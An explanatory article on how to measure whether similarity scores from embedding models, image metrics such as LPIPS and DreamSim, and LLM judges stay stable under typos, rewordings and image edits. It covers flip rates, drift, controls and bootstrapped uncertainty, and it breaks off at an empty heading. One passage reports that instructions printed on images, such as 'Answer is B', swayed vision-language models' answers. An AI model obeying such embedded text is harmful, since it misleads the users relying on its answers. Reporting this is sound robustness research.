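# How Stable Are AI Models' Similarity Judgments Under Small Changes to the Input?

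## How models judge similarity and what stability means

Many systems use a model to measure how alike two items are. A search engine compares a query with documents, a phone compares a face with a stored photograph, and a company's database software compares entries to find duplicates. The model's output is a similarity judgment, and it is stable to the extent that it stays the same when one of the items changes slightly.

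A shop's customer database makes a simple case. It holds two entries, "Katherine Morley, 14 Mill Lane" and "Kathy Morley, 14 Mill Ln". A model gives the pair a score of 0.96, the shop's software merges every pair that scores 0.90 or more, and the two entries become one customer. Now suppose that a clerk had dropped a letter and typed "Morly" in the first entry. The score comes out at 0.86, the software keeps the entries apart, and one woman has two accounts. (The figures are illustrative, but the arithmetic further down reproduces them.)

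### Four forms of judgment

The 0.96 is a score for one pair, on a scale where 1 is the highest value. Merging is a threshold decision, meaning that the software treats the pair as the same customer if the score is at or above a fixed cut-off, the threshold. The margin, which was 0.06 before the typo, is the distance between the score and the threshold.

In a forced choice, the model compares two candidates with a reference and chooses the one with the higher score. Psychologists have long given people the same task, called two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), and much of the human data on image similarity comes in this form. A ranking sorts any number of candidates by score, as an image search does.

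A perturbation, meaning a small change to an input, affects these forms differently. The resulting change in the score is called score drift, and the dropped letter caused a drift of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.80, the shop would have merged the entries with or without the typo, but with a threshold of 0.90 the same drift causes a flip, meaning a change in the decision. In a forced choice, perturbing the reference can move both scores at once, and if both fall by 0.10 the choice stays the same. But if the candidates score 0.81 and 0.80, a drift of 0.02 in one of them can reverse the choice. Rankings of large collections contain many near-ties like this, so the order can change halfway down the list while the top result stays the same. Testers therefore need to check whichever form the system acts on, because the size of the drift alone doesn't determine whether a decision changes.

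### Where the score comes from

The usual method starts from embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, by which a model represents an item, and training pushes the vectors of related items to point in similar directions. The score is then the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the first customer entry has the embedding (3, 4) and the second has (4, 3). Multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the score is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the typo moves the first embedding to (5, 12), which has length 13, the sum becomes 5 × 4 + 12 × 3 = 56 and the score falls to 56 / (13 × 5), or about 0.86. The angle between the vectors grows from about 16 degrees to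 about 31.

Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the embeddings, not their length, so (6, 8) would also have scored 0.96 against (4, 3). Two different items whose embeddings point the same way score 1. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes cosine similarity as common practice for comparing images too. The paper turns it into a distance that it calls a pseudometric, meaning the distance can be zero between things that are not identical.

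Researchers have also built learned metrics for images, formulas for the distance between two pictures whose parameters come from training. A small distance means a high similarity. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel tracks human vision poorly: blur looks like a large change to a person and barely alters the pixel values. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) as a remedy. LPIPS runs both pictures through a neural network that has already learned some other visual task, such as classifying photographs, and takes the activations, the numbers that each layer produces at each position in the picture. It scales the activations at every position to unit length, subtracts one picture's from the other's, multiplies each channel of the difference by a learned weight,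 and adds up the squares. It then averages over positions and sums over layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers l of [ average over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖² ]

Here ŷₗ and ŷ₀ₗ are the scaled activations of the two pictures at layer l, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. If every weight is 1, the formula is equivalent to computing cosine distance at each position. The simplest version of LPIPS learns only the weights from human judgments (1,472 of them for one common network).

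*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduces a metric of the same name for similarity in pose, layout and content, which a comparison of small patches misses. The metric joins the embeddings of three large vision models into one long vector and takes 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance. Fu and colleagues tuned about 0.67% of each model's parameters on people's choices of which of two pictures was more like a reference. Training applied a penalty unless the preferred picture was closer to the reference than the other by at least 0.05, so a correct choice was still penalized if the margin was too small. The joined embeddings matched people's choices in 90.8% of test cases before the tuning and in 96.2% after it.

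A language model can also judge similarity if the user puts both items in a prompt and asks for a score or a verdict. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro two images and a phrase naming an aspect, such as colour or pose, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 10. Because the order of the images could alter the answer, they averaged the scores from both orders. A tester using this method can't detect a drift too small to change either whole-number score, and the smallest detectable change in the average is half a point. Unlike LPIPS and DreamSim, though, a prompted model lets the user specify which aspect to compare.

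### Stability against a stated set of changes

Some changes to an input should change a model's similarity judgment. For example, if two customer entries describe the same person and someone overwrites one with another person's details, the similarity score should drop sharply. A claim of stability must therefore specify the set of changes T that it covers. A decision about items a and b is stable with respect to T if, for every change t in T, the decision about t(a) and b is the same as the decision about a and b. A score is stable if it changes by no more than a chosen tolerance, such as 0.02, under every change in T.

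For images, the set of allowed changes can be defined by their size. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) counts a forced choice as robust at radius ε if it stays the same under every perturbation δ of the reference image with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A choice can be robust at one radius and flip at a slightly larger one, so a robustness figure means little without its radius. Text has no comparable measure. The closest is the number of edited letters or words, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed.

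A model might be asked to score how similar "The pump is safe to restart" is to "You can switch the pump back on". If a typo turns "restart" into "restert", the score should stay the same, because any reader would still understand the sentence. This is a meaning-preserving change. Inserting "not" before "safe" is also a small edit, but it is a meaning-changing one, so the score should fall a long way.

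A model can be oversensitive, so that a typo lowers the similarity score, or insensitive, so that the score stays high even when an added "not" reverses the meaning. Fixing one fault can easily worsen the other. If an engineer reduces the model's response to all small edits, typos will affect the score less, but so will negations, and a test made up only of typos would show only improvement.

Neither the size of an edit nor its kind determines whether it is harmless. Changing "14 Mill Lane" to "15 Mill Lane" alters one character but names a different house. When Fu and colleagues altered images to see what DreamSim depends on, mirroring the reference image affected its choices less than any other alteration, including removing colour or shading. Low sensitivity to mirroring is useful in a search for copies of a photograph, but it would be a fault in a system that compares road signs pointing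 left and right.

Wang and colleagues trained a model, TPIPS, that takes a named aspect as part of its input. They used it to score each frame of a synthetic video, in which the camera circles a teacup, against the first frame. The score for "number of cups" barely changed. The score for "number of spoons" dropped when the cup hid the spoon, and the score for "cup handle position" changed sharply as the handle passed from the right side to the left. The same camera movement preserves meaning for one purpose and changes it for another, so test designers have to label changes according to what the test is for.

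A judgment can also be perfectly stable and worthless. A model that returns 0.70 for every pair never drifts, so it correctly ignores typos but also ignores every inserted "not". With a threshold of 0.90, the shop never merges anything, and with a threshold of 0.60, it merges all its customers into one. In a forced choice, the two candidates always tie, and breaking the tie with a coin toss would match a person's choice half the time. Less extreme cases are harder to spot because a model that responds weakly to everything still gets the easy pairs right. Any measure of stability, such as the share of decisions that flip, therefore needs to be paired with a measure of correctness that includes meaning-changing edits.

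### Human judgments as a standard

Checking whether a similarity judgment is correct requires a standard. Record matching has a factual standard, since two entries either belong to the same customer or do not. For most other similarity tasks, the best available standard is human judgment, but psychologists have known for decades that people's similarity judgments don't always follow the rules that distances between points do.

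Distance is the same in both directions, but Tversky's classic paper, *Features of Similarity* (1977), showed that rated similarity often is not. Two groups of 77 students rated 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. One country in each pair was more prominent, and on average students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. When asked to choose between phrasings, 66 of 69 people preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. The asymmetry also appeared in a task without ratings, in which people judged whether letters flashed on a screen were the same. They wrongly called two letters the same 17.1% of the time when the comparison letter was contained in the standard (as F is in E), and 12.4% of the time when the standard was contained in the comparison letter.

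His explanation, the contrast model, treats each item as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

The function f measures the salience of a set of features. A ∩ B is the set of shared features, and the other two sets contain the features that only one item has. People judging how similar a is to b focus on a, so a's own features count more and α is larger than β. Suppose f is 5 for the shared features, 1 for the small country's own features and 4 for the large country's, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The small country's similarity to the large one is 5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.5, and the large one's similarity to the small one is 5 − 2 − 0.25 = 2.75.

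Cosine similarity is symmetric by construction, so it cannot reproduce this asymmetry. How much that matters depends on the task. Tversky granted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. His model predicts it when the question has no direction ("how similar are a and b to each other?"), as in a search for duplicates. His result also does little to justify an LLM judge whose score changes with the order of the items, since the human asymmetry has a predictable direction. People judge the less salient item to be more similar to the more salient one than the reverse.

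Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Tversky doubted that similarity follows this rule as well. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. DreamSim's distance allows such cases because it is 1 minus the cosine, which, as Croce and colleagues note, breaks the triangle inequality unless one takes its square root. For example, if three vectors lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance between neighbouring vectors is 0.29, but the distance between the first and last is 1.00, which is more than the two smaller distances combined.

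The Jamaican example works because the basis for comparing the countries shifts from geography to politics. This dependence on context is the more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use human judgments as a standard. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, quote an earlier argument that the weight of a feature varies with the task and the surrounding items, so there is no single answer to how similar two things are. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, and two people who answer differently may both be right.

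Wang and colleagues have since measured what is lost when similarity is reduced to a single score. They collected about a million human votes on some 24,000 sets of three images, asking which image was the odd one out in a named aspect. Two randomly chosen votes on the same question agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the prompted models, agreed with a random voter 58.4% of the time, DreamSim 50.5% and LPIPS 46.2%. DreamSim's 50.5% is consistent with its earlier 96.2% because this task offers three options instead of two, the voters disagree among themselves, and DreamSim gives the same answer whatever aspect the question names.

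The two datasets behind LPIPS and DreamSim also differ in how the experimenters handled disagreement. For both datasets, online workers had to choose between two altered versions of a reference picture.

| | BAPPS (Zhang and colleagues) | NIGHTS (Fu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | patches of 64 × 64 pixels, mostly from photographs | whole images from the generator Stable Diffusion |
| Typical differences | blur, noise, shifts, compression, flaws left by image-processing software | pose, perspective, shape, number of items, foreground colour |
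| Size | about 188,000 triplets, 484,000 votes | 20,019 triplets, about 7 votes each |
| Split votes | kept | discarded |

For BAPPS, Zhang and colleagues gathered two votes per triplet for training and five for testing, and people spent about three seconds on each. They kept triplets on which people disagreed, and scored a metric on each triplet by the share of votes that matched its choice. If a share p of people choose one candidate, a typical person scores p² + (1 − p)² on average. When the votes split four to one, that is 0.68, while a metric that always sides with the majority scores 0.80. Across the test sets, people scored 73.9%, which is the level of a typical person and which a metric could in principle exceed. Ordinary classification networks with no tuning scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, and older formulas scored about 63%.

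Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that are automatic and shared by everyone. They began with 100,000 triplets and ran ten rounds of voting, dropping a triplet as soon as anyone dissented. They kept those with at least six unanimous votes, which left about a fifth of the original set. DreamSim's 96.2% agreement with human judgments was measured on these triplets, so it is weak evidence of how well the model matches people on pictures they hesitate over.

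Selecting for human agreement is mostly an advantage in a stability test. If seven people agree and the perturbation is too faint for them to notice, a model that switches away from their choice has clearly made an error. That is harder to conclude when five people split three to two, because both answers are defensible.

Both teams also showed people a picture and an altered copy in quick succession and asked whether the two were the same. In the NIGHTS version, which showed each image for half a second, people judged 20.4% of the altered pairs to be identical. An alteration that people cannot see probably should not change a similarity judgment. The same test does not work for text, because readers notice a typo but discount it. A tester has to ask them whether the meaning has changed.

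## Designing a stability test and reading its numbers

A stability test takes pairs of items that a model has already judged, changes one item in each pair slightly, and compares the new judgments with the old ones. Most of the work is making sure that a changed judgment reflects a fault in the model and not in the test. A tester needs to first specify the judgment being tested and how it will be used, then list the changes and the effect each should have on the score. The next steps are to check that each edit makes the intended change, run controls, measure stability, and report the uncertainty.

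### Fixing the judgment and the changes

The shop in the earlier example merges customer entries that score 0.90 or more, so its test should use entries from its own database and record which ones would be merged at that threshold. Average scores on public sentence pairs would be a poor substitute.

The choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of changes. Two entries picked at random almost always belong to different people and score far below 0.90, so a typo is unlikely to merge them. A test on random pairs would therefore find hardly any flips, even if the model were very unstable. It's better to sample pairs from several score bands, with plenty near the threshold, and report a flip rate for each band. The overall rate for the live system is then the average of the band rates, weighted by how often each band occurs in use.

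Everything else that can move a score has to stay fixed, including the model version, the prompt, the software that cleans the text and the model's numerical precision, which is easy to overlook. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) reworded multiple-choice medical questions and counted how often 16 language models changed their answers. On one of their two question sets, rewording changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer an average of 3% of the time at 16-bit precision and 7% of the time in a compressed 4-bit form. Testing only the 4-bit version on that set would therefore have overstated how often the 16-bit version changed its answers. Most of the other models they compared shifted less between precisions.

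The list of changes should reflect what happens to inputs in practice. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) imitated ordinary typing by changing letter case, removing punctuation, swapping characters, replacing characters with ones from neighbouring keys and adding spaces. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) offers a software tool with 68 text changes. It applies one change per call, and for changes that don't need a language model, the same settings always produce the same altered text. Applying one change at a time also shows which change caused a flip. Testers who combine changes need to record the order, because putting "hello world" in title case and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld".

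Next, the tester writes down what each change should do, before seeing any scores. Otherwise it is tempting to decide afterwards that an awkward flip was reasonable. The shop's list might begin like this:

| Change to one entry | Expected result | Fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| "Morley" becomes "Morly" | drift of at most 0.02, no flip | oversensitive |
| "Lane" becomes "Ln" | drift of at most 0.02, no flip | oversensitive |
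| "14 Mill Lane" becomes "15 Mill Lane" | score falls below 0.90 | insensitive |
| "Katherine" becomes "Kenneth" | score falls below 0.90 | insensitive |

When an edit changes the meaning, the tester rarely knows what the new score should be, but can still require the edited pair to score lower than every harmless variant of the same pair. This check works on any scale, and a model fails it if a typo lowers the score more than a wrong house number does.

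### Checking that the edits do what they claim

A rewording can lose part of the original meaning without anyone noticing, and the model would then be right to lower the score. The most direct check is to ask people, but the wording of the question matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns against asking raters how similar two texts are, because they may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. It proposes asking instead whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and accepting an edit only if its average rating reaches a set cut-off.

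Human ratings are slow to collect, so testers often check that a rewording keeps the original meaning with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The check has to run in both directions. "The patient has chest pain that spreads to the left arm" entails "the patient has chest pain", but the reverse doesn't hold, so checking only whether the original entails the rewording would miss that the spread to the arm had been left out.

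Alkaeed and colleagues combined this check with two others. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each of 200 questions in ten ways, for example by replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three inference models then checked the 2,000 rewordings. A rewording passed if at least two of the models gave a probability of 0.85 or more to entailment in both directions and a low probability to contradiction. Two language models reviewed the 1,776 rewordings that passed and rejected 23. A clinician also reviewed all 1,776, without seeing the language models' decisions, and later reinstated eight of the 23, which left 1,761.

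The clinician's verdicts are good evidence that the accepted rewordings were sound, though they come from one person. We can't use them to judge the 224 rewordings that the inference models rejected. If some of those were valid but unusual phrasings, the finished test is easier than real clinical language. Alkaeed and colleagues also chose the 0.85 cut-off partly by looking at which rewordings the language models accepted, so the two automatic filters weren't independent.

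They chose inference models because they consider embedding similarity a poor filter for clinical text, since it often misses changes in negation, timing or severity. For example, they say "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as highly similar despite having opposite meanings. They base this claim on that example and earlier work, and did not measure it themselves.

There is a stronger reason to avoid such a filter in a test of similarity judgments. Suppose a tester filters edits with the embedding model under test, keeping an edit only if the model gives the original and edited texts a high similarity score. The filter removes harmless typos that lower the score too much. It also keeps an inserted "not" that barely lowers the score, and the edit is then wrongly labelled as meaning-preserving. Both kinds of fault disappear from the results. A different embedding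 model with similar weaknesses would cause much the same problem.

An embedding filter can leave the results ambiguous even in other kinds of test. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, used a cut-off of 0.90 cosine similarity for its paraphrases. Paraphrases involving negation flipped the answer 39.4% of the time, compared with 7.7% for those that replaced a word. A cosine filter can't show whether the models handle negation badly or some of the paraphrases changed the question.

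A language model can also act as the filter. Tran had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether the original and altered texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning. Because a "same meaning" verdict is uninformative if the text has hardly changed, he also measured edit distance, the number of single-character edits between the two texts, scaled to their length. Embedding similarity would have added less because it correlated more strongly with the judge's verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.57, compared with −0.37 for edit distance). Tran describes edit distance as nearly orthogonal to the verdicts, although −0.37 is some way from zero.

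The judge accepted every change to formatting but only 74% of changes to words, such as typos, dropped words and synonyms. It accepted an average of 67% of the edits meant to be harmless, and 15% of the edits Tran included as a negative control, which deliberately changed the content. The acceptance rates therefore differed clearly between the two groups, but the judge wasn't reliable on single cases. For example, it accepted a rewording that turned a question beginning "What is the capital of France" into one beginning "Why did the capital of France". The published table cuts off the rest, but the two seem unlikely to be the same question.

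| Check | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | can apply the standard that the use requires | slow, and sensitive to how the question is put |
| Inference models, both directions | catch negation and dropped details | may reject valid but unusual phrasings |
| Language model as filter | can follow detailed criteria | makes mistakes in both directions |
| Embedding similarity | cheap | misses negation, and shares the faults of the model under test |

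People can rate every edit if there are only a few hundred. For thousands, a sensible compromise is to screen the edits with an inference model or a language model first, then have people rate a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected ones.

Image changes need the same scrutiny, because rotating a picture can change what is on the left. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, rotated images by 30 degrees to test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. To check that altered layouts weren't causing the changed answers, they also tried blur and compression, which don't move anything in the picture. On 100 images, blur changed 8.0% of answers and compression 7.4%, about the same as many of the geometric changes.

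### Running controls

The simplest control compares an item with itself. With cosine similarity, the score must be 1 if the model gives the same embedding both times. A lower score usually points to a fault in the surrounding software, such as shortening a long text on only one side of the comparison. An LLM judge is not guaranteed to give two identical texts the top score, and some don't.

Self-comparison also gives the other scores a reference point. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) asked language models to score pairs of identical reports and pairs that differed by one negation, such as "with disc lesion" and "with no disc lesion". If identical pairs average 9.2 out of 10 and negated pairs 9.0 (invented figures), the negation has barely changed the judge's scores, though neither number would look odd alone. Human raters need this control too. *A Geometry-Inspired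 Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) had online workers rate the similarity of original and altered texts, and of two identical texts. The paper suggests that workers found it harder to tell whether two texts were identical when they were long film reviews than when they were short news items.

Another control repeats the same call to measure noise. An embedding model on fixed hardware should return almost the same numbers each time, but a language model that samples its output may not. Suppose a judge gives a pair a score of 7 half the time and 8 the other half. Two calls on the same text then differ by 0.5 on average. If a tester adds a typo and measures an average absolute drift of 0.5, the typo may have had no effect. Similarly, a judge that answers "match" 90% of the time will give different answers in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs of repeated calls.

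Averaging over more calls reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so the tester has to estimate the rest. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked a model each exam question 20 times on its own and 20 times with irrelevant text in front of it. They then simulated 1,000 experiments in which the text had no effect, by drawing both groups of answers from the 20 calls without it, and averaged the apparent instability. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the measured instability was 6.5% and the simulated noise was 2.2%. Subtracting the noise leaves 4.3%. A tester of an LLM judge can follow the same procedure with similarity scores in place of right and wrong answers.

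Testers who have access to a model's answer probabilities can avoid sampling noise. Alkaeed and colleagues read the probabilities that each model assigned to the five answer options and took the most probable option, so repeated runs gave the same result. That result may not match the answers of a live system that uses sampling.

Sending unaltered items through the whole editing process is also worthwhile, because the tester needs to know how much drift the process causes by itself. For example, a program that opens an image and saves it without edits may still compress it slightly.

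### Measuring drift, flips and changes of order

Suppose a search system compares a query with five stored documents and shows those that score 0.85 or higher. A user then makes a typo in the query. The scores below are invented.

| Document | Score before | Score after | Drift | Shown before | Shown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.02 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.88 | 0.84 | −0.04 | yes | no |
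| C | 0.86 | 0.87 | +0.01 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.83 | 0.86 | +0.03 | no | yes |
| E | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.01 | no | no |

Let sᵢ be the score of pair i before the change and sᵢ′ the score after it, with N pairs in total. Score drift has a signed and an absolute average:

mean signed drift = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ′ − sᵢ)

mean absolute drift = (1/N) Σᵢ |sᵢ′ − sᵢ|

The five drifts add up to −0.03, so the mean signed drift is −0.006. Without their signs they add up to 0.11, so the mean absolute drift is 0.022. The typo flipped two of the five decisions, so B is no longer shown and D is shown instead. A tester who looked only at the signed average would conclude that the typo had almost no effect, and the number of documents shown would seem to confirm this, because it is three both before and after.

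Comparing the average signed drift with the average absolute drift helps show whether changing the threshold would fix the problem. If every score had fallen by 0.03, the two drifts would be the same size, and lowering the threshold by 0.03 would restore every decision. If the absolute drift is large but the signed drift is near zero, scores are moving in both directions, and no single threshold can correct that.

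It is safer not to divide the drift by the original score. Ackerman and colleagues criticise the performance drop rate, a common measure that does this. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is an 87.5% drop, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a 700% gain, and the percentage change for a rise from zero is undefined. An average of these percentages depends mostly on the items that started low.

The basic measure for decisions is the flip rate, which has two versions when a tester applies m changes to each pair. Let Dᵢ be the decision about pair i before any change and Dᵢₜ the decision after change t. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if false.

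flip rate per perturbation = (1/(N × m)) Σᵢ Σₜ 1[Dᵢₜ ≠ Dᵢ]

flip rate per item = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₜ 1[Dᵢₜ ≠ Dᵢ]

The rate per perturbation is the chance that a typical change flips a typical decision. The rate per item is the share of pairs that flip under at least one change. In the example, both are 40% with a single typo. If a second typo flips only document C, three of the ten altered comparisons have flipped, so the rate per perturbation drops to 30%. But three of the five documents have flipped at least once, so the rate per item rises to 60%.

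Flip rates ignore whether a decision was right. If the tester knows the correct decision yᵢ for each pair, robust accuracy combines stability with correctness:

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minₜ 1[Dᵢₜ = yᵢ]

The minimum covers the original input and every allowed change, so a pair counts only if the model judges it correctly every time. Suppose A, B, C and D are all relevant and E is not. Before the typo, the model is wrong only about D, and after it, only about B. Ordinary accuracy is 80% both times, but robust accuracy is 60%, because the model judges only A, C and E correctly both times.

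*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar but more general distinction between stability under small perturbations and adversarial robustness, which it defines as 1 minus the greatest risk that any allowed attack can cause.

Testers can't try every allowed change, so they use a worst-case search, an optimisation that looks for the most harmful one, and report the accuracy that remains. Because the search may miss some harmful changes, the reported figure may overstate the model's worst-case accuracy but can't understate it. A certified radius, where one is available, guarantees that no change up to a stated size will flip the judgment.

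Rankings need measures of order. Top-k overlap compares the set K of the k best results before the change with the set K′ after it. A common version is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of results in both sets by the number in either:

top-k overlap = |K ∩ K′| / |K ∪ K′|

The top two documents were A and B before the typo and A and C after it. One document is in both sets and three are in at least one, so the overlap is 1/3. Some testers instead divide by k, the number of documents in each set, which would give 1/2, so testers should state which formula they used.

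Kendall's tau uses the whole list. It takes every possible pair of results and counts how many keep their order (P) and how many reverse it (Q):

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

A tau of 1 means the order is unchanged, and −1 means it is completely reversed. The typo changes the order of the five documents from A, B, C, D, E to A, C, D, B, E. Of the ten pairs, only B and C, and B and D, have switched places. The other eight keep their order, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. This version of tau assumes no ties, so it is a poor fit for an LLM judge that gives whole-number scores, which often tie. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties.

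Tau gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top. In a search over thousands of documents, tau may fall because near-tied results swap places too far down for users to see, while top-10 overlap stays at 1. Tau can also stay near 1 for a long list even though the first result has changed.

| Form of judgment | Main measure | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Score | mean absolute drift | signed drift, and drift in the worst cases |
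| Same/different decision | both flip rates | robust accuracy |
| Choice between two candidates | flip rate of the choice | change in the margin between the candidates |
| Ranking | top-k overlap, with k set to what users see | Kendall's tau |

### How averages hide flips

Large tests of question answering show the same cancellation seen in the five-document example. Wani and colleagues report their main results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. They used four samples of 3,500 images and made about 24 altered copies of each image by shifting, cropping, rescaling or rotating it, or by printing text on it. The model's answer changed for 7.9% of the copies, but 37.6% of the images had at least one copy for which the answer changed.

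Accuracy fell by only about 0.16 percentage points across 83,783 altered copies, because 2,821 right answers became wrong while 2,690 wrong answers became right. These counts are close partly because some copies contained printed text, such as "Answer is B", naming an answer the model had not chosen. This text could mislead the model when it was right but also correct it when it was wrong. Without those copies, 2,136 answers became wrong and 1,809 became right, a net loss of about 0.45 points, even though 5.4% of the remaining copies changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

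The two flip rates also show that the flips were concentrated in a minority of fragile images. If every copy had an independent 7.9% chance of flipping the answer, about 86% of images would have flipped at least once in 24 attempts, but only 37.6% did. Those images flipped about five times each on average. A system given only typical images would seem more reliable than the 7.9% suggests, and one repeatedly given fragile images would seem much less reliable.

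A rate per item is hard to interpret without the number of changes tried on each item, because each additional change is another chance for the answer to differ. Wani and colleagues made one rescaled copy of each image, so the rate per copy and the rate per image were both 7.9%. They also made eight copies of each image shifted sideways. Only 6.2% of these copies changed the answer, but 16.8% of images had at least one copy that did. Shifting therefore appears less harmful than rescaling when measured per copy, but more than twice as harmful when measured per image.

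One severe change can also dominate the result. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) applied 27 changes to each image. For five open models, the answer changed for 4% to 9% of the altered images, and 23% to 52% of the original images had at least one altered version that changed the answer. For GPT-4o, that second figure was 93%, but printed instructions alone changed the answer for 92% of the images, and no other type of change did so for more than 19%. Reporting each type of change separately keeps readers from mistaking the effect of printed instructions for sensitivity to small shifts.

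Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found similar cancellation in text. They placed about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of random made-up words before each question and measured the change in accuracy. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the average change was 0.0 points, but the average absolute change per question was the 4.3% mentioned earlier. Among the tenth of questions with the largest drops, accuracy fell by 19.7 points after correction for noise. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with 2.4% and 10.0 points, but neither figure could be inferred from its average change of +0.3 points. Ten thousand tokens is not a small perturbation, though as few as ten had a noticeable effect.

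These studies recorded whether models changed their answers to questions. None measured similarity, so their percentages do not estimate how often similarity judgments flip. Changes in opposite directions would still cancel in a signed average of similarity scores, as they do with any scores. Cancellation also occurs with much gentler edits. When Tran swapped easily confused words in science questions, each model's accuracy stayed almost the same, even though about fifty of its answers changed.

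Models with the same flip rate can also differ in how much accuracy they lose. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports flip rates of about 19.5% for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano under one type of change, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT. Qwen more often switched from one wrong answer to another. In a same/different decision, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. When a system picks the best match from many candidates, it can also flip between wrong answers, so the test should count right-to-wrong, wrong-to-right and wrong-to-wrong flips separately.

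### Reporting uncertainty

Altered versions of the same pair are not independent evidence. Suppose a tester applies ten changes to each of 200 pairs, and 10% of the 2,000 comparisons flip. Treating all the comparisons as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. But if 20 pairs flip under all ten changes and the other 180 never flip, the test has only 200 independent observations, and the margin is about 4.2 points.

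The usual solution is to bootstrap whole items. The tester draws 200 pairs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps all ten variants of each pair, and recalculates the flip rate. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the flip rates gives the interval. Ackerman and colleagues resampled in groups like this, as did Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, who kept all the repeated calls for a question together. If several pairs share an item, as when one query is paired with five documents, the query and its documents should also stay together.

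A result of zero flips also needs a confidence interval, but the bootstrap can't provide a useful one because every resample also has zero flips. If none of 200 independent pairs flips, the true flip rate per pair could still be as high as about 1.5%, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no flips in 200 pairs. A shop with 100,000 pairs like these could then have up to about 1,500 flips.

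If a tester picks the tenth of pairs with the largest drift and reports their average from the same data, the figure will be too high, because chance inflated the measured drift for some of those pairs. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang therefore also split their repeated calls in two, using one half to choose the worst questions and the other to measure the loss on them. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the loss among the worst tenth was 30.7 points without the split and 23.5 with it.

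Results from one model may not apply to another. In the same study, the questions that improved or worsened for one model had almost no relation to those that did for another, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Rosenfeld and colleagues, however, could use the stability of small open models to predict which questions much larger models would answer correctly. The two findings are compatible if instability partly reflects a question's difficulty, while the effect of a particular change depends on the model. Testers can reasonably reuse a set of difficult pairs, but they need to measure flips again for each new model or version.

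## Testing text embeddings with small edits

Embedding tests that combine harmless and meaning-changing edits usually compare three texts. For example, the original might be "The pump is safe to restart", the rewording "You can switch the pump back on", and the foil, which looks like the original but means something else, "The pump is not safe to restart". The model passes if it scores the original as more similar to the rewording than to the foil. Because this is a forced choice, it needs no threshold. The test is deliberately hard because the foil keeps all six words of the original, while the rewording keeps two.

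*SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, applies the same idea to academic papers, legislation and news articles. A measure passes on a document if it rates a copy with typos or synonyms as most similar to the original, a summary as next, and a copy with negations or altered facts as least similar. This standard is strict for long texts, because one added "not" leaves nearly all of a bill intact, and someone searching for the bill might reasonably want the altered copy to rank above a summary.

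### Sentence Smith

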